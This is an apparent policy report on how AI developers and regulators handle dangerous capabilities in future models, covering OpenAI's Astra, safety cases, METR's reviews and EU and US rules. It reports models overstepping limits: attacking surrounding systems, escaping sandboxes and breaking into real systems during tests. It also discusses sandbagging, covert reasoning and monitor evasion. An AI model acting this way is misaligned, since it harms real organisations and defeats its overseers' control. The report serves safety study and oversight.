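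OpenAI had prepared little of this in advance. Its 2025 framework called for halting further development of any Critical model until the company had specified the safeguards such a model needed, but left those safeguards to be specified later. In July and August 2026, OpenAI was still working out stronger security requirements for its research systems.

The delays were considerable. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and held its largest run for longer. On 18 August, a significant number of its Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, and kept some smaller experiments on hold even after restarting the large run. The incident and the Astra finding came close together, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay each one caused.

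Monitoring added a continuing expense. OpenAI estimated that it used roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitored, though this varied a lot between types of work. Simple detectors checked the model's internal activity at every token and passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. When these found a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they could not, they had to pause the work, whereas in June they had let a suspicious evaluation continue.

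On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. It had also scored 100% on an existing benchmark. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from flaws that had only recently become public. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

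OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and it extended its monitoring to all customer use involving tools. The company had used the delay to build a test based on the Hugging Face incident, which gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. An advantage of learning from present models is that OpenAI could not have designed this test before it knew what had gone wrong.

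The August precautions were needed. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have run Astra under weaker controls for another 25 days, and the model did turn out to be Critical. One case does not show that the next warning will be right, but it does show that an assessment can change from "cannot rule out" to "has reached" in less than a month.

The case also gives some support to testing the present model. OpenAI found the danger before release, responded within a day and needed less than a month to prepare for launch. But it was lucky that the Hugging Face incident, which involved models it had not rated Critical, had already forced it to start rebuilding its security. If OpenAI had built the stricter test environments earlier, it could probably have avoided some of the harm and part of the August pause.

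The precautions had drawbacks for users too. Axios reports that the limits on Astra would also stop some agencies and businesses from finding and fixing their own security flaws. The monitors could interrupt long tasks that had nothing to do with security. A person using ChatGPT could review the action and continue, but the task of a program connected directly to the model would stop. Needless caution in cybersecurity can therefore reduce safety as well as convenience, because attackers can still exploit flaws that defenders do not find.

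### A simple rule, and why it does not settle the dispute

Decision theory offers a simple way to compare the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Let C be the cost of a precaution that turns out to be needless, and L the extra loss from acting late if the danger is real. Acting early has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and waiting has an expected cost of p × L. The developer should therefore act early when

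p > C / (C + L)

If C is 1 and L is 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so a developer that is 97% sure the model is harmless should still take precautions. Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out a dangerous ability in Claude Opus 4 or Astra, which suggests that they put the probability well above 2%. With these values, both were right to act, whatever later evidence showed.

The threshold changes a lot with L. The table's last column shows how many needless precautions a developer should expect for each necessary one if it acts whenever the probability is exactly at the threshold.

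| L, if C is 1 | Act when the probability exceeds | Needless precautions for each necessary one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 17% | 5 |
| 50 | 2% | 50 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 500 |

A developer that believes L is 50 should therefore accept up to fifty false alarms for each real danger. If false alarms reduce trust, they also make the next precaution harder to take, so C should include some of that damage.

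People disagree about L by much more than a factor of ten. L is the size of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that acting late would cause it. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but nobody has good data on the chance that acting late would cause such harm.

An invented example shows how much the threshold depends on L. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on running a model, monitoring at OpenAI's rate would cost $20 million, and a catastrophe would cost $200 billion. If a dangerous model without monitoring has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, L is $200 million and the threshold is 20/220, or about 9%. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, L is $2 million and the threshold rises to 20/22, or about 91%. Two careful companies with identical test results could therefore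 use the same rule and reach opposite decisions if they estimated that chance differently.

L is also smaller if a rival has already published an equally capable model, because one company's precaution then prevents less harm. Anthropic has used a related argument against pausing unilaterally. The answer also depends on whose losses count. A developer pays for most of the computing and bears the delay, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore set L too low and take precautions too late.

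C also has no single value. It was small when OpenAI planned for High cyber abilities in December 2025, and much larger when the company paused training the next summer. It makes sense to apply the rule to each precaution separately. Protecting the weights rarely inconveniences customers, and theft is permanent, so even a small probability of danger can justify that protection. Refusals that block routine biology inconvenience users every day, and the developer can tighten them later, so they need a higher probability of danger to justify them.

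A precaution can also be early without being wasted. If a later model reaches the threshold six months after the developer installed its safeguards, the developer has run them for six months unnecessarily and may have to redo some of the work. Less has to be redone if the safeguards carry over to the successor, and rapid progress shortens the wait.

Finally, the rule compares acting now with waiting until it is too late, but a developer can sometimes wait for better evidence and still act in time. OpenAI needed 25 days to confirm Astra's hacking abilities, so a short pause was enough to get a clear answer. In biology, the results of an eight-week trial took much longer to reach the public and left the main question open. Waiting for proof is therefore more reasonable for hacking than for biology, provided the developer has already secured its test environment.

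## How can red-teaming and safety cases reach beyond the present model?

A developer can wait for better evidence only if its existing safeguards hold in the meantime. Red-teaming results and safety cases can go out of date when attackers get better tools or the developer trains a stronger model. Developers have some ways to test and make safety arguments in advance, but these depend on assumptions they can check only by testing the finished successor.

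### Why a safeguard can weaken without changing

A red-teaming result depends on the attackers as much as on the safeguard. Suppose a filter misses one disguised request in 10,000. A person writing 20 such requests a day would need 500 days, on average, to get one through. A program sending 10,000 a day would need one day. If the filter stayed the same but a newer model wrote disguises that worked ten times as often, the program would need about 2.4 hours.

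Real attacks are more complicated than this, because attackers learn from their failures and a developer can close an account that sends thousands of suspicious requests. But if a developer reports only that its red team found no way past the safeguards, readers learn little about whether that will still be true next year, especially if the team worked by hand. Readers also need to know how much time, money and automation the team had.

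### Testing against tomorrow's attackers

A developer can give its red team better tools than outside attackers currently have. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes using the company's strongest models, with large computing budgets, to attack the closed environments where it trains and tests new models. The attacking models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain the software they run), reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had tried to isolate.

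The model in training may eventually be better at hacking than the models that tested its environment. Giving the testing models a large computing budget partly makes up for this, since extra tokens improved results on AISI's hacking tasks about as much as a year of new models did. An agent with a large budget today can therefore roughly stand in for a successor with an ordinary budget, but not for a successor with a large one.

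Past failures also make useful tests. OpenAI made a test from the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic could do the same with an incident at AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

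Suppose a successor repeated the exercise and behaved well in all n runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true failure rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 43 runs, that is about 7%. This would be a clear improvement on nine failures in 43, but far from proof that the problem had gone. Training may also have taught the successor to pass this particular test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes this point about companies' alignment benchmarks, saying it is hard to tell whether a model behaves better or has learned to game the measure.

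OpenAI has also tried to predict a new model's everyday behaviour by simulating its deployment. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026) reports that the company's June 2026 study drew on about 1.3 million conversations and that its predictions had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If OpenAI predicted that a behaviour would appear in one message in 10,000, such an error would mean the true rate was one in 15,000 or about one in 6,700. The method could not measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, which could still occur up to 500 times in 100 million messages. It extends testing to cover a model's first months of use, but it needs a finished model.

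Developers can also check the auditors by repeating a blind test like that of Taylor and colleagues with each generation of models. If the auditors miss a flaw that the developer deliberately trained into a model, their methods may no longer work on more capable models. But as with the password locks, a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that develops by itself.

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (objectionable behaviour across a wide range of situations) that it does not know about. Its experiments with deliberately flawed training led it to conclude only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", and it relies on other evidence for the stronger claim.

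### Where an inability argument breaks

The inability argument in the template by Goemans and colleagues goes from a threat to a proxy task, then to a test setup, and finally to a result. The template also lists *defeaters*, reasons a step might fail. The table shows the assumptions each step requires, again using the example of a non-expert who wants to attack critical infrastructure.

| Step | What the developer claims | What it has to assume |
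|---|---|---|
| Threat | The model does not raise a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice | This is among the easiest routes to serious harm |
| Proxy task | A model that fails certain hacking puzzles could not give that help | The puzzles and the pass mark reflect real attacks |
| Test setup | Automated runs or trials with people cover the ways an attacker would use the model | Attackers will not use it in a very different way |
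| Result | The model scores below the apprentices | The testers drew out its full relevant ability |

A better scaffold invalidates the last step of the argument. The puzzles may still be good stand-ins for real attacks, and the recorded score is still correct, but it no longer measures what an attacker can get from the model. Goemans and colleagues would have testers keep improving their prompts, tools and fine-tuning until they know of no approach that would predictably improve performance much. That standard depends on what testers know at the time, so a model that meets it can later fail it without any change to its weights.

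They suggest watching public leaderboards for new techniques and setting the pass mark low enough to leave room for those techniques to improve. Leaderboards will miss some methods because some people have reason to hide theirs. A state might also fine-tune the model on a private collection of software flaws that the testers have never seen.

The developer needs a new result for a successor, because the old score came from testing different weights. The developer can often keep the same threat and proxy task, which saves a lot of work. But if the new model solves every puzzle, the developer has to find harder ones or rely on safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra.

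Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but propose attaching probabilities in future work. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in each of the four steps, given that the earlier ones hold. Its confidence in the whole argument is then 0.95^4, or about 81%. If a new scaffold lowers its confidence in the last step to 60%, its overall confidence falls to about 51%. The model may still be harmless, but the developer has much less reason to claim that it is.

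### Which arguments carry over to a successor

A developer that can no longer argue that its model is incapable of serious harm has two other options. It can argue that safeguards would stop the model or its users from doing such harm, which researchers call a *control* argument. Or it can argue that the model is disposed to behave well even where it could do harm, which Goemans and colleagues call *trustworthiness*.

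Many safeguards, such as sandboxes and controls on access to the weights, are easy to reuse with a successor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes layers of such safeguards at every stage: sandboxes during research, close monitoring during internal use, and further protections against misuse after release.

The evidence that the safeguards work is harder to reuse. A sandbox that contained one model may not contain a successor that is better at hacking, and monitors of written reasoning may catch less, as OpenAI's findings about Astra suggest. The developer therefore has to attack the same safeguards again with the successor, or with something equally capable. This should take less time than building the safeguards did, so renewing the control argument should be easier than making it the first time.

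A safety case can rest on a model's dispositions, since a trustworthy model should remain safe as it becomes more capable. To extend that argument to a successor, which is a different model, the developer has to show that training has given it the same dispositions. Anthropic claims in its report that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones.

This kind of precedent is useful but is weak evidence on its own. Even if ten earlier models had all been trustworthy, and the new one came from exactly the same process, the formula above would allow a failure rate of up to 26%. The process also changes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses several problems that Anthropic disclosed, including a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour. Among its report's limitations, Anthropic lists that abilities and tendencies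 may change suddenly with scale.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case

The August report combines all three kinds of argument. It covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026, chiefly Mythos 5 and a stronger model for internal use only, which Anthropic calls Model 2. In its section on misalignment, Anthropic divides the risk into three types: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that is pervasive, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. As Mowshowitz explains, it then breaks each type into three factors:

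risk = P × H × U

P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Good dispositions lower P and good safeguards lower U. Inability can lower both H and U, because a weak model does less damage and is easier to catch.

Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*. Mowshowitz reports that this claim rests on tests in which the models were bad at reasoning without writing out their steps, keeping things out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. He thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less so. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

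Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is misaligned, and safeguards would miss 5% of the harm it could cause. If a successor were better at hiding misalignment and the safeguards missed 50%, the risk would be ten times as high, even if the chance of misalignment and the potential harm stayed the same. The developer would also have less reason to trust its 1% estimate, because a misaligned model that hides well can pass alignment tests.

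In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues) put the risk from that summer's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic later concluded that its claims supported a rating of "very low" but settled on "low" because of increased uncertainty.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples missing from the report's public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was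 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic and METR gave the July models a similar rating for different reasons. The difference matters little for those models but a great deal for their successors. Some of Anthropic's confidence could carry over if its alignment training and monitoring were strong, but if the models were safe mostly because they were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each improvement in capability leaves less reason for confidence.

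Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted parts or vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. The review is better evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument than about the models.

METR's other work suggests that a claim that a model can't do something can weaken quickly. In June, METR thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model still sometimes misread nuanced instructions and, on one open-ended project, chose poor measures of success. But it solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve.

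By November, METR had gained much more access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A developer and an outside reviewer can therefore disagree, months afterwards, about whether a model had passed a warning level by a given date. This disagreement does not show that the models could hide their intentions, which is a different ability. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that such capabilities "are getting harder to measure", so later models may be harder still to judge.

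A developer that used a general capability index to decide whether an old safety argument still applied could also miss a jump in the ability the argument was about. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on one such index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

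Direct evidence also supports METR's concern about monitoring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three but missed the fourth, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system in January. Anthropic discovered it only in August, so the company could not have considered it in its February Risk Report.

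Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than Anthropic had for the model's original safety case, and it would be a good starting point for a successor's case.

Mowshowitz would also like future reports to project the risks from models that do not exist yet. Anthropic limits its misalignment section to present models, except that it considers whether a present model could corrupt a future one, for example by poisoning its training data or hiding flaws in code. If so, a mistake about today's model could undermine the evidence about the next one.

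### Reopening the argument

A new scaffold can make a safety case out of date. In a *dynamic safety case*, the developer states in advance which events or dates will trigger a review of the argument. In the simple version included in Goemans and colleagues' template, the developer watches for new kinds of attack and follows a written protocol for revising the case. If the danger emerges quickly, the developer follows an emergency protocol for taking the model offline.

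Suppose a model scores 30% on a set of hacking tasks and the developer's threshold for dangerous ability is 50%. The developer could promise to reopen the safety case if a new scaffold raises a similar model's score by 10 percentage points, if someone uses the model in a kind of attack the case did not consider, or after three months regardless. The first two conditions work only if the developer notices the change, so the deadline limits how long it can rely on an old argument.

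Outside reviewers can also reopen a case. In May, METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. It promised another review if the revision materially affected its opinion.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in dynamic cases. Harm can spread before anyone notices the warning, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a successful model. A stated condition helps with the second problem only if the developer has also said what it will do when the condition is met.

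It is also unclear how long the intervals can safely be. Cotra argues that it is hard to bound risk confidently even for a few months, because AI systems that improve their successors might suddenly become much more powerful. If she is right, a safety case that expires after six months could fail well before then, and the developer would have to rely on conditions it can monitor every day.

### Safety cases for models still in training

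OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Developers would therefore have to make a safety argument before the model is finished. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that the complex behaviour emerging at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

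Such a document has to be based on the current checkpoint, the training tasks, the environment that contains the model and the company's ability to stop training, because it cannot rest on tests of the final model. Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article on the guidelines, describes what OpenAI wants the document to cover. Developers should look for training tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. They should repeatedly attack the containment and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training should pause automatically.

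As part of the review, another member of the team writes a dissenting report on possible flaws in the case, with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. A research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case. Any one of them can veto the run, although all the reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model. Bu adds that the company should have a plan to pause all affected runs immediately if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. This plan makes the safety case dynamic in practice.

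The guidelines also cover harm that one model passes to the next. According to ITHome's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, for example to generate training data or grade another model's answers. Without these records, a developer that discovers a flaw in one model cannot tell which successors it may have affected. ITHome also reports that OpenAI paused training of its newest models the same day, after agents had behaved unexpectedly and gained access to sensitive areas.

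OpenAI was still putting these practices in place when it published them. The public guidelines describe what a good safety case should contain but are not a completed case for a particular run, so outsiders cannot yet judge how much confidence OpenAI would require before letting a run continue. It is also hard to say how much more capable the model can become during a run before the original argument no longer covers it. A developer could address this by setting a capability limit in the safety case and pausing the run for a new case when a checkpoint reaches that limit.

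### The objection from safety engineering

Engineers who write safety cases for aircraft and power stations have criticised how AI researchers use them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York object that most work on AI safety cases tries to justify a finished system at deployment. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that tests, such as firing birds at an engine, are only one part of the argument for its safety.

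They also object that the template by Goemans and colleagues supports the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack directly with evidence, such as monitoring arrangements, without an argument that connects the two. This gap matters for successor models because, although good monitoring may help a developer respond to a new attack, the developer still has to explain why that response would be fast enough for a more capable model.

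Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm a decision already made. A developer can avoid this by starting the case early enough to change the model, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data or rejecting a design that would make the model's reasoning harder to read. OpenAI's training guidelines are a step towards this. But Feakins and colleagues also criticise proposals to write a separate case for each stage, because decisions in one stage affect the risks in the next. By that standard, a case for a training run should lead into the case for internal use and release.

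The comparison with aircraft is limited because an engineer can usually predict from well-tested physics how a thicker wing will behave, whereas nobody can reliably predict which dangerous abilities or tendencies a change in training will produce. Careful development decisions are therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for an aircraft, and developers still need to test every successor. The stronger part of the criticism is that developers should start managing the risk before those tests.

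Cotra, writing in a personal capacity and not for METR, doubts that reviewers should concentrate on verifying safety cases yet. She considers companies' claims about losing control of AI too imprecise to confirm or refute, and wants outside investigators to produce and publish more evidence first. That evidence would also help with successors, because a rival or an academic who can see how a monitor failed on one model, rather than just a verdict of "low risk", can test the next model for the same weakness.

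## What do regulators require for capabilities not yet shown?

Outside reviewers usually see only what a developer agrees to show them, but a regulator can demand more. In the European Union, it can now demand information about models that a developer has not finished or even started. The most detailed rules of this kind are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. American rules mostly require developers to publish their own safety plans and follow them.

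### The legal force of the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act describes these duties in general terms, and a code of practice sets out one detailed way to meet them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate. Companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, while other companies have to show compliance another way.

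Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code of Practice, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which contains the text of the safety chapter, warns that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them during the first year. On 2 August 2026, its AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to fix a problem or withdraw the model, and impose fines, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese news article. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) puts the fines at up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Companies have until August 2027 to make models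 released before August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. With so few people for this work, the office will depend heavily on what companies report about themselves.

### Measures that look ahead

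Under the Code, each company writes both a framework describing how it manages systemic risks and a report on each model. Several measures require companies to consider models they do not yet have.

Under Measure 1.1, the framework divides each main risk into tiers based on what a model can do. The company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies, but it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It must also outline the protections that each tier would require.

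To see what such an estimate could look like, suppose that a company's best model has a time horizon of 40 hours and the next tier starts at 100 hours. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(100/40) ≈ 1.3

If the horizon doubles every four months, the company will reach the next tier in a little over five months. It would take about four months if the horizon doubles every three months, and about nine if it doubles every seven. The company could report a central estimate of five months and a range of four to nine. Even if the range turned out to be wrong, the AI Office could use the error to judge the company's next forecast.

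Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, between full assessments. The company chooses in advance what will trigger these tests and justifies its choices. A trigger could be a date, an amount of computing used in training, a stage of development, wider access for users, a new tool, or more computing for each answer. The last trigger is sensible because AISI found that a larger token budget alone could greatly extend the hacking tasks a model can finish. A worrying result should lead to a broader test or a full assessment.

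Under Measure 1.3, the company reviews its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate. The review must cover how the company expects to develop, release and use its models over the next 12 months, so a review of existing models alone would not satisfy the measure.

Measure 7.3 requires a company's report on each model to outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, how later versions and more advanced models may differ from current ones, and which new safeguards it intends to add. This gives the AI Office direct information about likely successors, though Samwald and colleagues accept that such plans may change.

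Measure 4.2 is the most demanding. Under it, a company that can reasonably foresee a model's risks soon becoming unacceptable must act before it continues with development, release or use. It could add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model. But the Code does not define "soon", and the company is the first to judge what is acceptable.

### Which measures set a number?

Measure 4.1 requires a company to include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate", but the measure doesn't specify its size. The margin must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, errors in the assessment (such as weak elicitation), and safeguards that fail or that someone gets around. The company should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. A company whose tests have repeatedly missed dangerous abilities should therefore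 widen its margin.

The company must describe the margin in its model report. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold, similar to the triggers in a dynamic safety case. But a company could choose a narrow margin and write a long justification for it. The AI Office would then have to show that the margin was inappropriate, and would probably need its own tests or forecasts to do so.

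Measure 7.6 requires a company to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months on each model that is among the most capable it has on the market. The company can skip the update if the model has not changed, if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception avoids duplicate work, but it depends on the company releasing the new model on time.

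A company must update the report sooner if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. Further training, new tools, more computation per answer and serious incidents can all do this. So can developments outside the company, such as a much better testing method. A new scaffold or elicitation technique could therefore trigger a reassessment even if the model's weights haven't changed. If the company's own change makes the update necessary, it must finish a new full assessment before customers get the changed model. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable" time to finish the assessment.

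Appendix 3 requires testers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, to avoid missing capabilities and reduce the risk of sandbagging. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of likely misusers and the tools and scaffolding the company expects customers to use. This is close to the view that testers should outdo likely attackers but need not find the model's absolute limit. The appendix gives no minimum number of tokens, attempts or fine-tuning runs. Its main figure is an example of appropriate testing time, at least 20 business days for most risks and testing methods.

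The Code is more precise about attackers in its security rules, which describe a non-state attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Testers could try to match that attacker's resources when they elicit a model's hacking abilities. AISI paid about $10 on average for an attempt with 50 million tokens, so €1 million would buy on the order of 100,000 attempts, which is far more than most release tests are likely to include.

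### How companies have responded

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is both the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires and the framework that California law requires. It defines three tiers for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control, but gives no dates or probabilities for reaching the next tier. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" without giving a figure. For example, it treats a model as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI cannot rule this out.

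Some of OpenAI's wording is weaker than the Code's:

- The Code requires lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run them.
- The Code lets a company skip the six-monthly update if a model's capabilities have not changed. OpenAI sees no need for one if they have not *materially* changed, so a series of small improvements might never lead to an update.
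- OpenAI applies the framework to internal models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

Astra has also reached the highest hacking tier in OpenAI's May document. That tier describes the same abilities as the Critical level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Astra reached by September. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI would have to define one before it could estimate when a successor will pass it. A company that defines only one tier above its current models can easily be left with none when progress is fast.

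Google's April 2026 framework doesn't give dates or probabilities either. Its alert thresholds trigger action when a model gets close to a critical level. Google recommends a level of security for each critical capability in advance, but says it may not choose specific protections until a model reaches the critical level, because it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate. This may satisfy the Code, which requires only a high-level description. Once a model reaches the critical levels for AI research or misalignment, Google reviews high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research.

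Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy.

OpenAI and Google have published no dates, but they may have made estimates privately. The AI Office receives each company's full framework within five business days of its approval, while the public gets at most a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive material. Companies could still publish more than they do. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document based mainly on the Code, includes a section for estimating when a developer may reach higher tiers. If the estimates stay private, outsiders cannot compare them with what happens.

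Companies have disclosed more about elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the reported practices of eight companies with Appendix 3. These practices include flexible token limits in hacking tests and several attempts per question in tests of weapons knowledge. Both are useful, but the Code gives no figure for how many tokens or attempts are enough.

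### When someone else modifies the model

Anyone with the weights can change a model after its developer has assessed it. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which accompany the Code, the person who makes the change takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For example, someone fine-tuning a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would become a provider after using more than 10²⁵.

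Modifiers often do not know how much computing the developer used and cannot estimate it. In that case, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

The rule is clear and spares small companies duties they could not meet, but it doesn't cover most of the modifications that matter for safety. Dombrowski and colleagues showed that removing refusals takes very little fine-tuning, so someone who stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model would almost never become its provider under this rule.

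Most of the responsibility therefore stays with the original developer. The Code requires the developer to make its safeguards robust enough for the way it releases the model, taking fine-tuning attacks into account. This is reasonable, because only the original developer can test the model before anyone else has the weights. The requirement also means the developer's assessment has to cover other people's future modifications, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss.

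### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, broadly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Each must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. According to the National Law Review, companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

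SB 53 addresses internal use more explicitly than the Code does. A company's framework has to cover risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the company sends the state regular summaries of these risks. The law does not require a forecast of the next model's capabilities or a safety margin. A company has to define its own capability thresholds and can revise them if it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic supported the law partly because it would stop companies from quietly dropping their commitments as models become more capable or competition grows, though companies can still drop them openly.

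The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops this ban and closely follows SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Because it requires disclosure instead of restricting dangerous releases, it does less to stop a developer that has reason to expect harm.

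A federal law could extend this approach nationwide. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a national framework based on what the state laws have in common. The Institute for Security and Technology lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among these laws.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that President Trump published it on 29 September 2026 with the signatures of six American companies. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, though Meta has not signed the EU Code.

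The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on dates for four of its goals. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, with no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government was considering making the accord binding.

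The four deadlines concern how companies organise their oversight and do not set capability levels that would trigger action. The deadlines could still help, because Stelling and colleagues found that companies' policies fall furthest short of the industry's best practice in risk governance. The median score there was 20%, while the best practices combined would score 75%. But auditors will need to know which models to examine and what standard to apply, and companies are due to hire them before the control standards are ready.

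The table compares what the four sets of rules cover.

| Rules | Model as released | Later modifications | Internal use | Future models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
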